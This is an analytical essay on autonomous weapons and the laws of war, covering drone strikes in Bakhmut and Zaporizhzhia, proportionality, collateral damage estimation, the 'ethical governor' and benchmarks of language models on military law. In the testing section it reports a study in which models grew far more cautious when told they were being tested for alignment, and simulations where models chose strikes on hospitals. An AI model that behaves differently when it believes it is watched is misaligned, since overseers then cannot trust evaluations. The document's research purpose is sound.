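Nobody recorded the attack, which is the main reason for doubt. The unit relied on what the piloted drones found to infer that the quadcopters had killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy, a drone manufacturer, also said that he did not oversee the test, according to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, another account based on New Scientist's report. He called the test a one-off. Ukraine's defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, though he said that officials were discussing with manufacturers whether to relax the rule.

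Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats the deaths as fact and as probably the first of their kind. But experts cited in The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (August 2026) knew of no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. That description reasonably fits the Bakhmut evidence too, since one manufacturer's plausible claim is not confirmation.

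If the account is accurate, the drones operated in a defined area, and ten of them could make at most ten attacks if each could strike only once. But there seems to have been almost no limit on the type of target, because Kokhanovskyy said that the drones would destroy everything they found in the area. Avoiding unlawful attacks therefore depended on the area containing only lawful targets. It might have been fair to assume that there were no civilians at the front line, but that would not have protected a wounded soldier or one who wanted to surrender.

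### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The evidence for the second case is stronger, though people still dispute what it shows. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone heading for a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering. It killed a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, published by Tom's Hardware, summarises the findings of a New York Times investigation into the strike.

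Operators had sent the drone towards that petrol station, and its onboard software chose the exact point to hit. The intended target was most likely propane tanks, according to Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the same investigation.

Ukrainian air defence officials said that the drone flew with about five others and that none emitted radio signals. The drones had no antennas for remote control. Investigators recovered small Nvidia computers containing images of the terrain and code that listed the categories of object the software could attack. Neither the images nor the code was encrypted, so investigators could read the target list directly.

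The accounts differ on where these computers were found, which affects the strength of the evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that the drone that killed the three people carried one. The Insider, in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, reports that experts found them in the wreckage of other Russian drones. If The Insider is right, the case for autonomy in this strike relies more on the missing antennas and the drone's similarity to the others. The evidence comes largely from the Ukrainian side, which had access to the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, nonetheless called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians.

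The description "fully autonomous" in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, is also debatable. The ICRC's definition excludes a weapon that locks on to a target people have already chosen. The software selected the target if the operators chose the station and left it to find any tank there, but it only steered the drone if they had already picked out those particular tanks.

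Definitions also affect whether autonomous weapons are reported as already in use. In November 2026, 24 часа's *Гутериш настоя за ограничения върху оръжията, способни да убиват без човешка намеса*, citing the German news agency DPA, reported that experts saw no evidence of fully autonomous weapons in armed conflict. The ICRC, which counts mines and ships' guns as autonomous weapons, calls such weapons a fact of current conflicts.

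The Russian operators apparently limited the type of target and used something close to a limit on area. Neither limit prevented the three deaths. The ICRC's rule restricting targets to military objectives by nature would have excluded this target profile, because propane tanks at a petrol station are civilian objects unless circumstances such as military use make them lawful targets. Better image recognition would only have made the drone more likely to hit the tanks.

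The drone may have hit the wall for reasons unrelated to choosing targets, since a drone with a human pilot can also hit a building. A limit on what the drone might attack could not have prevented that accident, but keeping such drones away from places where civilians live would have. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But the operators also selected a petrol station in a city, where an explosion could foreseeably kill people whether or not the drone hit the tanks.

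Zaporizhzhia's defenders have since put plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to interfere with drones' image recognition. This may protect the tanks, but nobody can be sure what the drones will attack instead.

### Weapons that target people

The ICRC thinks limits can make some autonomous attacks on objects acceptable, but it wants a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. It argues on legal grounds that a person can become protected within seconds, by surrendering or being wounded, and can show this in countless ways. Users would have to foresee at launch whether an unknown person would be protected at an unknown moment, and a general target profile is unlikely to cover every sign of protected status. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant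 risk of breaking the law.

Tightening the other limits does not remove this difficulty. Even with a ten-minute limit, a soldier has time to surrender. A cap of one attack still permits the weapon to kill him, and removing every civilian from the area does not protect him. The ICRC adds that swarms of such weapons might break the rule against denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The Bakhmut test came close to that if "everything will be dead" was a literal description of it.

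The autonomous targeting of humans also raises moral objections. In 2023 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called it "a moral line that we must not cross" (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General, President of International Committee of Red Cross Jointly Call*). Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) also argues for a ban and notes growing concern about algorithmic bias. Software that recognised some groups less accurately than others could put them at greater risk.

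The Help Net Security opinion piece *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* instead proposes limiting the targets of autonomous weapons to combatants and military objectives. This does little to answer the ICRC, since it leaves open how a machine would identify a combatant.

Wood and colleagues claim that context and limits usually matter more than the system itself. For example, a gun could be placed on a riverbank that civilians left months ago and limited to ten minutes of operation at night, while enemy troops try to cross, shooting only at people who are firing from the opposite bank. Its target profile is based on firing, which sensors can detect from flashes and sound, rather than on whether a person is a combatant. Someone who is firing is neither unconscious nor, at that moment, surrendering. The likely alternative is to shell the whole bank, which could also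 kill people who are wounded or surrendering.

This is a strong reply to the claim that limits could never be enough. A soldier might drop his rifle just after his last shot, but a human gunner could also react too late to spare him. The ICRC's wording refers to significant risk and realistic situations, so it does not strictly rule out an exceptional case.

The ICRC can accept the example and still defend a ban. It acknowledges that states have banned weapons whose use would not always be unlawful, after weighing their military usefulness against the risks. States restricted landmines in 1980 and tightened the restrictions in 1996. Most then decided that these were not enough for mines triggered by people and agreed to ban them in 1997, but left anti-vehicle mines legal. Restrictions on the gun might also prove insufficient, because an army under pressure could widen its target profile from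 people who are firing to people who are armed, and then to anyone on the far bank.

A ban would also be somewhat easier to check than a rule allowing such guns only on empty riverbanks. The investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read which objects the drones' software was meant to attack, and an inspector could check whether a similar list included people. The category names alone would not be enough, though, because a weapon might need to recognise people in order to hold its fire.

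On balance, the case for a ban better supports a general rule for armies than a judgement that every possible use is wrong. A ban would have a drawback in the riverbank example, where the troops might have to use mortars instead.

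## Specifying proportionality

A weapon can keep to its permitted targets, area and hours and still kill more civilians than the law allows. The rule of proportionality limits that harm but sets no numerical threshold. Making a machine follow the rule requires turning at least part of it into something the machine can measure, and some parts are much easier to measure than others.

### The wording of the rule

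The proportionality rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the incidental civilian deaths, injuries and property damage it may be expected to cause, taken together, "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

Article 57 requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to be excessive. If it later becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, or that the target is not a military objective, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

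"Incidental" harm is a side effect of an attack. Deliberately attacking civilians breaks the rule of distinction, whatever the military advantage. The harm that counts includes deaths, injuries and damage to property, but the article mentions only civilians. Harm to enemy soldiers who are fighting does not count, and lawyers disagree about whether harm to wounded soldiers does.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" refer to what people believe before the attack. Chapa (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle*, uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's distinction between judging an act on the evidence available at the time and judging it on the facts. Suppose a commander shells a barracks after a week of careful surveillance, and the shells kill a group of visiting schoolchildren whom nobody saw arrive. The attack may have been proportionate on the evidence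 but not on the facts. Chapa thinks we should use the evidence to decide whether to blame the commander and the facts to decide whether the harms were just. He also argues that armed forces have a duty to improve their commanders' predictions, which would bring the two judgements closer together. For AI systems, that means improving the software and teaching commanders how it fails.

The military advantage must be "concrete and direct", which excludes vague hopes such as a general loss of enemy morale. Several states, including the United Kingdom, have declared that they assess the advantage from an attack as a whole, not from its isolated parts, so the definition of one attack also matters here. If an army counts forty drones as one attack, it can weigh the civilian deaths from all forty against a single large objective instead of having to justify each drone's attack separately.

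"Excessive" is the hardest word to specify. The ICRC's online casebook describes the rule as forbidding attacks when the civilian harm "outweighs" the advantage, and Chapa uses the same verb. That verb suggests that harm and advantage can be measured in a common unit, but nobody has such a unit for a destroyed bridge and a dead child, and the treaty does not supply one.

Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded in good faith from the information reasonably available. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol allows commanders a "fairly broad margin of judgement". Two competent commanders could therefore reach opposite decisions about the same attack without either breaking the law, so engineers sometimes have no single correct legal answer to program.

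Harm that is not excessive can still be unlawful. According to the report of an ICRC expert meeting, incidental harm is lawful only if the attackers also took all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise it. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that attackers must exhaust those precautions before and during any assessment of proportionality. If an army could spare two people by waiting an hour, without disadvantaging itself, it must wait, even if two deaths would not have been excessive.

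### Other meanings of the word

Going to war is proportionate if the good that the whole war will do justifies the destruction. A state that expects thousands of deaths from a war over an uninhabited rock would fail this test even if every attack it made complied with article 51. A related legal test applies when a state decides to defend itself against an armed attack. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, treats the use of AI in that decision as a separate subject.

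Public statements often blur these tests. JURIST's *Gaza Exposes the Limits and Dangers of IHL’s Proportionality Rule* (2025) reports that an Israeli military spokesman, asked in December 2023 about an estimate of two civilians killed for every Hamas fighter, called the ratio "tremendously positive". The article notes that he may have meant the proportionality of Israel's self-defence overall.

The ratio of civilian to fighter deaths across a whole war cannot show whether particular attacks were lawful. If nine attacks each kill two fighters and no civilians, and a tenth kills two fighters and forty civilians, the overall ratio is two to one, but the tenth attack may have been grossly excessive. The ratio also counts dead fighters, whereas the proportionality rule concerns military advantage, which might come from destroying an unstaffed radar.

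Police officers must match their force to the threat and give weight to the suspect's life. An officer may not shoot an unarmed shoplifter who runs away, even if no bystanders are at risk. In war, a soldier can often lawfully shoot an enemy soldier who is running away, and the enemy's death does not count as harm under article 51.

A state that answers a cyber attack outside war must keep its response in proportion to the injury it suffered. If another state takes its tax website offline for a day, the injured state might be justified in disrupting the servers responsible, but not in cutting off a region's electricity. During a war, a cyber operation that amounts to an attack is subject to the rules on attacks. The attackers must take more care as the risk to civilians rises, according to *Principle of precautions*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE.

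### Do autonomous weapons make going to war disproportionate?

Some critics of autonomous weapons appeal to proportionality in going to war. They argue that because machines reduce a state's own casualties, its leaders may go to war more readily. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, find three faults in this objection.

The first problem with the critics' argument is that it overlooks how hard proportionality is to calculate. Someone has to predict deaths and economic damage and compare them with moral harms, such as a possible violation of dignity when a machine kills. To show that autonomous weapons will increase war overall, critics would also have to predict how each war affects the length and severity of the next. Blanchard and Taddeo, following Michael Walzer, think there is no general rule for predicting this.

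They also accuse both supporters and opponents of confusing proportionality with precision. Engineers can measure a weapon's precision on a test range, but proportionality depends on the purpose and circumstances of its use. This is just as true of individual attacks, since a missile that hits its target exactly can still cause excessive harm if that target is one soldier in a crowded café.

The third complaint is that critics assume machines will make war more frequent but otherwise leave it the same. Nuclear weapons and drones changed what people understood war to be, and autonomous weapons may do so too, which would make it harder to compare the number of wars before and after their introduction.

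The point about precision is the most convincing. The point about calculation is weaker as a defence of the weapons, because a government that cannot estimate the harm a war will cause cannot show that the war is proportionate either. Blanchard and Taddeo do not claim that autonomous weapons are acceptable. They accept that the fear of more frequent wars is pressing, but think proportionality is the wrong principle for addressing it. That seems right, since one can object to making war easier to start without calling every resulting war disproportionate.

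### What a planner can calculate

Armed forces predict the civilian side of the comparison through collateral damage estimation. Planners choose a weapon and an aim point, then work out how far the blast and fragments could kill. They identify the buildings and public places within that distance and estimate how many civilians will be in each at the time of the attack. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

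Expected civilian deaths = n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + n₃q₃ + …

Suppose an army wants to hit a parked staff car on a city street. In this example, n is the number of civilians in a place and q is the chance that the attack kills any given one of them. All the numbers are invented.

| Place | Chance of death per person | People at 10 a.m. | People at 3.30 p.m. | People at 2 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café terrace | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
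| Pavement | 0.1 | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Flats | 0.01 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| **Expected deaths** | | **2.0** | **4.1** | **0.6** |

The weapon and the target are the same in each column. The estimate doubles in the afternoon mainly because children are walking home from school, and it falls at night because the terrace and the pavement are empty. If the car will still be there at 2 a.m. and nothing is lost by waiting, the duty to take precautions rules out attacking at 10 a.m.

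Each number in the table is uncertain. A bomb's accuracy is usually measured by its circular error probable (CEP), the radius within which half of the bombs land. Chapa reports that it was roughly 1,200 feet for American bombing in the Second World War and about 25 feet for the first laser-guided bombs in Vietnam. If the errors follow a bell-shaped pattern in two dimensions, the share of bombs that miss by more than r metres is 2 to the power −(r/CEP)². For a bomb with a CEP of 10 metres, about 6 percent miss by more than 20 metres.

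The number of civilians is often harder to estimate than the effect of the bomb, and software may help. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) discuss a US Department of Defense report on tools for checking information about the civilian environment, including an AI assistant called AskSage. The tools reportedly cut the time needed for these checks by 97 percent during an army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey point out that nobody has independently verified this claim and that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate. They also argue that such tools may raise the legal standard, because the law requires feasible precautions and technology can make more precautions feasible.

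Two attacks with the same expected death toll can also carry very different risks. An attack that will almost certainly kill two people has an expected toll of about two, as does an attack with a 2 percent chance of bringing down a block of flats and killing a hundred. A commander might reasonably treat them differently, but a program that receives only the expected toll cannot tell them apart.

Even a perfect estimate of civilian harm would cover only one side of the comparison. The military value of killing the officer in the staff car depends on other facts, such as whether he has a capable deputy and whether his brigade is about to attack. Staff could give him a score of 70 out of 100, but somebody would then have to decide how many civilian lives each point is worth. That decision is the judgement the rule requires, so using a score only means making it earlier. The same applies to any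 program that makes the comparison, including the proportionality step in the "ethical governor", a proposed software check on a weapon's use of force.

### What cut-off values settle

Armed forces sometimes set a cut-off for expected civilian deaths. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the American "non-combatant casualty value", relying on a 2014 study by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a strike expected to kill 30 civilians reportedly needed approval from the secretary of defense or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the reported figure for urban strikes was 35.

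These values determined who had to approve a strike, but Drinkall says explicitly that they are not a legal standard. An attack with 29 expected deaths would be just under the Iraq cut-off but plainly excessive if its only purpose was to kill one sentry. An attack with 40 expected deaths would exceed the cut-off but might be lawful if it would destroy a missile that the enemy was about to fire at a city. The values also varied with the war and the mission, so Drinkall warns against reading a higher number as a change in moral principle.

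A cut-off on expected deaths works for people because someone is still supposed to judge each attack. If the estimate is below the cut-off, the local commander has to consider whether the harm is excessive, and if it is above, the question goes to someone more senior. A munition with a ceiling of three expected deaths makes no such judgement. If its estimate is two, it attacks, so the ceiling serves as permission to attack.

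*Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, warns of a similar change among people who use decision-support software, as they turn complex legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds. An officer who sees "2, limit 3" in green on a screen may feel the legal work is finished.

A numerical ceiling on civilian deaths is still useful as an extra restriction, provided nobody treats meeting it as proof that an attack is lawful. Without a number, a tired officer might accept ten deaths without noticing that they would have accepted only three the day before, and an investigator would have nothing to compare the decision with. A low ceiling also protects civilians when the people making decisions under it judge badly.

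### The commander who leaves the car

Suppose the officer in the staff car commands an enemy brigade that is preparing an attack. The army's commander decides that killing him would justify at most three expected civilian deaths, and sets that as the ceiling. The estimate for a strike at 10 a.m. is two deaths. At 9.40 the army launches a munition that recognises the car and needs twenty minutes to reach it. At 9.50 the officer gets out and drives away in another vehicle.

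The same people are on the terrace and the pavement, so the estimate is still two and the attack still meets the ceiling. But the army would now kill an expected two civilians to destroy an empty car. The car belongs to the enemy army, so it may remain a military objective, but its value is so small that the harm is excessive. (If he had borrowed a civilian car, it would probably have stopped being a military objective when he left for good, and distinction would forbid the attack as well.)

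Let H be the expected harm, C the ceiling, and M the most harm that a reasonable commander could accept for the anticipated advantage. M is a judgement, so nobody can look it up in a table. The munition checks whether H ≤ C, but the law requires H ≤ M. Meeting the ceiling therefore guarantees proportionality only while C ≤ M.

When the army launched the munition, H was 2, C was 3 and M was at least 3. When the officer left, M fell, perhaps to nearly zero, while H and C stayed the same. A better estimate of civilian deaths would not have helped, because the estimate was already correct. A lower ceiling would have helped only by also preventing the original attack.

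One repair is to make permission expire after a time that depends on how quickly the advantage may disappear. Suppose the army's commander accepted three deaths on the assumption that the officer was at least 90 percent likely to be in the car. If there is a 2 percent chance that he gets out in any given minute, the chance that he is still there t minutes after the last sighting is 0.98ᵗ, or about 90 percent after five minutes and 67 percent after twenty. Permission should therefore expire about five minutes after the last sighting, which rules out a twenty-minute flight unless somebody sees him again.

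The check must therefore be repeated. A new sighting at 9.56 would restart the five minutes and cover an attack at 10 a.m. But the check must verify the fact that gave the attack its value, and the munition's camera may confirm that it has found the right car without showing who is inside. The check must also cover the people nearby, since a tour group could have sat down at the café. Diakonia's *IHL principle of precautions in attack* similarly states that parties cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must consider changes on the ground.

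The last requirement is a way to cancel the attack, because a check is useless if nobody can act on the result. A person could send an order to abort, or the munition could break off unless it receives a fresh confirmation. The second option is safer because jamming would stop the attack rather than the order to cancel it. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, stresses that the law applies regardless of an army's capability, so a lost connection does not suspend the rule.

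Under these conditions, the enemy could save the officer by jamming the link, and the army would have to forgo some lawful attacks. There is also a gap of a few seconds before impact when nobody can stop the munition, as there is with an artillery shell. An army that finds the conditions too restrictive can choose a target whose value lasts longer, such as the brigade's headquarters or its ammunition store.

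Under Article 57, an army can't easily avoid the duty to cancel an excessive attack by failing to monitor it. The duty applies when it "becomes apparent" that the attack would be excessive, which may never happen if the army has stopped looking. But the article also requires all feasible precautions in choosing a weapon, so the army would have trouble explaining why it sent a munition it couldn't recall when a recallable one was available.

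### Who or what could make the judgement?

Many lawyers think that machines cannot make judgements of proportionality, partly because the law is addressed to people. Drinkall quotes the lawyer Marco Sassòli, who says that only human beings are "addressees" of humanitarian law, so a machine can neither obey nor break it. The Asser Institute's *Can ChatGPT solve legal dilemmas related to the military use* describes an informal early trial in which ChatGPT wrongly framed the issue as whether an autonomous weapon could fulfil the rules, when the responsibility belonged to the people using it.

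This settles who must answer for an attack, but not what tools they may use. A commander is responsible for relying on a map, for example, but maps are still useful. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* makes the stronger argument that proportionality takes contextual, qualitative judgement, which relying too heavily on computational models may displace. A bridge's military value may rise sharply overnight because a division has received orders to cross it, but a munition searching for bridges has no information about those orders.

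Others accept that a machine cannot make the judgement but think people can make it beforehand, if the conditions are narrow enough. The ICRC requires something like this when it asks users to judge in advance every strike a weapon might make. The staff-car case shows that the conditions must be narrow enough to keep both the expected harm and the advantage within the range the commander considered. A ship's gun firing at missiles on the open sea comes close to meeting this requirement. There are few civilians to harm, and the advantage is much the same each time because every missile it destroys might have sunk the ship.

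Judging proportionality beforehand is much harder when the target's value depends on one person's movements, or when people keep entering and leaving the area. Supporters of advance judgement can propose shorter missions and more frequent checks. But if the checks are frequent enough, a person is making the judgement during the attack rather than beforehand.

A third view is that capable models may eventually judge proportionality themselves. Language models learn from examples, and military lawyers also teach proportionality partly by comparing cases. If people can learn this judgement without a formula, the lack of one does not clearly rule out a machine learning it, although it seemed to when programmers had to write rules.

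Suitable training examples are hard to obtain, however, because armed forces keep many of their assessments secret, and a public record of an air strike may give the number of deaths but not the military advantage the commander anticipated. A model trained on past decisions might learn an army's bad habits along with its good judgement. Even a model that judged well would need reliable information about the café and the car. These are reasons to doubt that success is close, though it may still be possible.

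How proportionality is specified already matters in practice. According to the University of Amsterdam's *LegAId*, the US military requires its officers to use a platform called GenAI.mil, and the Dutch armed forces have their own language model, DefGPT. One expected use of such systems is to assess whether a planned operation is legal.

### Tests of language models

The easiest test is whether a model can answer questions about the rule. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The paper lists average scores from 81 percent for Mistral 7B to 95 percent for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o.

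One sample question concerns an attack that will probably cause 15 civilian casualties and bring a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attackers take feasible precautions. The wrong answers are that any civilian casualty makes an attack illegal and that civilians have no protection from incidental harm. A model can therefore answer correctly without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive. Another sample question, in the category "Proportionality and Necessity", is about how much force a unit may use in self-defence, so a score in that category mixes two senses of proportionality.

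Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether eight leading models would refuse prompts that explicitly violated humanitarian law. Most did, though the clarity and consistency of their answers varied. Such refusals help prevent obvious crimes, but a request for a disproportionate attack, such as "Strike the staff car at 10 a.m.", can look lawful.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, came closer to testing the judgement itself. They built 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Experts in military law wrote checklists for grading the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the legal constraints in 92 percent of opportunities, compared with 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Disproportionate force was the most common violation and made up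 38 percent of the total.

The small models matter because a munition cannot carry the hardware that large models need. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama-3.2-3B to save memory, its compliance fell to 7.5 percent. The small models also took an average of 17 to 31 seconds per decision, against a target of five. These figures will become outdated as small models improve, but they are a reason not to assume that a munition's software would perform as well as a large model on a server.

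Li and colleagues had three language models grade the answers against the checklists by majority vote, which is a problem because all three were among the nine models under test. The checklists also compare advantage with harm on the basis of past cases, so the experts had already made much of the difficult comparison. A high score shows that a model's recommendations agree with those experts, but not how the model would handle a case on which experts disagree.

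Drinkall tested which actions models choose when they are not asked a legal question, running 30 simulated crises with each of GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each simulation, a single model played six fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. The options included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital, and five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a railway station. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini-2.5.

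Drinkall assigned each of these ten strikes an expected death toll, using the average of three historical incidents. A strike on a bridge counted as 5 deaths and one on a hospital as 210. Across the models, the average toll of the chosen strikes rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones, which is worrying for anyone who wants a model's advice in a long crisis. But Drinkall did not assign the strikes a value for military advantage, so the results cannot show which strikes on bridges or railways were disproportionate. The strikes on hospitals violate the principle of distinction regardless of the expected toll. All three models are also fairly old.

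Newer models have a different weakness. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied five factors between "low" and "high": the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times. He then repeated the experiment with an added sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values, which brought the total to 12,800 answers.

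The extra sentence reduced the average willingness from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian victims had the largest effect on 12 of the 20 models when the sentence was included, whereas the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 when it was not. This changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support; the weight they gave to civilians did not clearly increase overall. The study concerns going to war, so it cannot show how the models would judge a particular attack, but it suggests that a model may look more cautious in an obvious test than it would be in use.

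Shoker and Dorsey object more broadly that static tests reveal little about military operations. They want armed forces to test the whole arrangement, including the data, the interface, the officers and the pace of work. They mention reports that some Israeli soldiers had only 20 seconds to validate a target. At that pace, both the quality of the model's reasoning and the officer's chance of spotting a mistake matter. The reports also weaken the case for human judgement as people exercise it in practice, since nobody can weigh a military advantage against civilian lives in 20 seconds.

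Proportionality is hard to test because there are no agreed answers, but researchers could still check whether a model's answers are consistent. They could describe the street at 10 a.m. to a model twice, once with the brigade commander in the car and once after he has left, keeping the expected deaths at two. A model that approves both attacks has not accounted for the fall in advantage, and researchers can identify this mistake without knowing the exact value of M. They could also keep the commander in the car and gradually add people to the terrace, to see whether the model changes its answer and then changes it back. A model that passed both tests might still accept far too many deaths, and people would have to judge that for themselves.

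## Enforcing limits in software

For a machine to obey a written limit, engineers have to turn the limit into a condition on data the machine has, and connect that condition to something that can stop an attack. "Stay inside square D-14 until three in the morning" is easy to convert, because the software only has to check the position and time, and break the firing circuit if either is outside the limit. "Do not attack hospitals" is harder, because no sensor directly measures whether a building is a hospital, so somebody has to supply a list of hospitals or a program that recognises them.

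### The ethical governor

The ethical governor is the best-known design for enforcing the law of war in software. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, describe a prototype they built at the Georgia Institute of Technology with US Army funding. They named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine running within safe bounds. Their software sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. It can allow, change or block a proposed attack.

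The governor applies prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war or a mission's rules of engagement. An obligation is an order to attack, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". Communications of the ACM describes the obligation as "human-generated", so the robot cannot create its own order to fire.

Each rule includes a logical expression about the scene. For example, the expression for the rule protecting cultural property is true when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. The governor keeps the rules derived from the law of war in a long-term memory, which nobody can change without two-key permission. Rules for a particular mission go in a short-term memory, and staff can turn them on or off.

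Let F₁, F₂ and so on be the active prohibitions, and O₁, O₂ and so on the active obligations. Each is either true or false of a proposed attack. Then:

Attack permitted = not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …)

The governor blocks an attack if even one prohibition is true, no matter how many obligations require the attack. It also blocks an attack if no prohibition or obligation is true, because no order calls for it. An army that forgets to write an obligation will therefore miss a target, but forgetting a prohibition may lead it to kill people the law protects.

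An attack that passes this test goes to a collateral damage estimator. The estimator starts with the most effective weapon on board and tries every release position from which that weapon would still destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the casualties and damage to buildings for the rest, and keeps the least harmful one. If that position would still cause too much harm, the estimator tries the next weapon. If no weapon has an acceptable release position, the governor blocks the attack.

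The amount of collateral damage allowed depends on the target's score for military necessity, from 1 to 5. A score of 1 justifies no collateral damage, 2 justifies "low" damage, 3 or 4 "medium" and 5 "high". Arkin and colleagues call these values purely hypothetical. Whoever sets them for a real war judges proportionality in advance.

### One attack request

In one of the simulations, an unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs finds an enemy convoy. There is a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. The aircraft proposes an attack, and the governor handles the request as follows.

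1. It converts sensor data and mission data into statements, such as that the target is an identified enemy convoy inside a permitted zone.
2. It checks the prohibitions. None is true, because the convoy is inside the zone and is not itself a hospital or a cultural site.
3. It checks the obligations. "Enemy convoys must be engaged" is true, so the attack may go to the estimator.
4. The estimator tries the GBU-12. In the prototype's invented figures, this bomb destroys military targets within 1,000 feet, damages buildings within 500 feet and harms civilians within 2,000 feet. The bomb can therefore land some way from the convoy and still destroy it, which gives the software room to move the impact point.
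5. It rejects points that would damage the hospital, because a prohibition forbids that. It also rejects points that would damage the apartment building, because the convoy's necessity score is only 2.
6. It finds a point that spares both buildings and permits the attack, although the bomb may kill people in the taxi.

The rule protecting the hospital is absolute. Protection for the flats depends on the necessity score, so a score of 5 might have allowed an attack that damaged them. The people in the taxi have no protection once the expected damage counts as "low".

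The search is also flawed because it starts with the most effective weapon and stops at the first one that gives an acceptable result. In the prototype, a Hellfire has a 20 percent chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90 percent for the bomb, but the missile harms civilians only within 20 feet. If the four missiles' chances are independent, firing all of them would have about a 59 percent chance of success (1 − 0.8⁴) and would probably spare the taxi. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the software never compares the two options. It finds the least harmful way to use the most effective acceptable weapon, but the duty to take precautions also covers the choice of weapon.

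### What the simulations showed

In the other scenario that Arkin and colleagues describe in detail, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The cemetery is inside a permitted zone but counts as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocks the attack and reports which rule it applied. The engineers had set the aircraft to attack every enemy it identified, so the restraint clearly came from the governor.

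These runs show that the logic works on a computer and gives the intended answer in cases its designers chose. They do not establish a success rate, and no opponent was trying to fool the system. Arkin and colleagues say they assume a robot can accurately tell combatants from noncombatants, which is the hardest part of the task. People supplied the necessity score, and the software cannot correct a wrong one. The engineers call the convoy's necessity relatively low in one place and moderate in another.

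Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, write that developers rarely build safeguards for proportionality and collateral damage estimation into military systems, and that doing so is arguably impossible. The governor is a partial counterexample because it estimates collateral damage, though with invented figures. Their doubt is more convincing for proportionality, because the governor takes the acceptable level of harm from a table that a person filled in by hand.

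The governor's structure can also be used outside weapons systems. Arkin told Robohub that his group had developed a version for health care, to help manage the relationship between patient and caregiver.

### Minimally just AI

The Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott have proposed a much simpler design, which they call minimally just AI. It only blocks attacks on people and objects that the law protects, and leaves all other decisions unchanged. They contrast it with more ambitious designs such as Arkin's, which also have to determine when an attack is acceptable.

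What goes in is a set of things to avoid: symbols such as the red cross, the coordinates of hospitals, schools and religious sites, and signs of surrender. What comes out is either an order to abort or nothing. In the notation above:

Attack goes ahead = a person has ordered it and not (F₁ or F₂ or …)

Scholz and Galliott want this in ordinary guided weapons as well as autonomous ones. A missile whose seeker recognised a red cross on a roof could turn away from a strike that a misinformed commander had ordered. They also mention a guided bomb aimed at a railway bridge as a passenger train unexpectedly arrives. They argue for the idea and call for tests, but give no results from a working weapon.

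The argument works well for strikes that would happen anyway. If the software misses a red cross, the missile hits a hospital it would have hit without the software. If it detects a red cross that isn't there, the army loses a lawful attack. So adding the software can save civilians and can hardly harm them directly.

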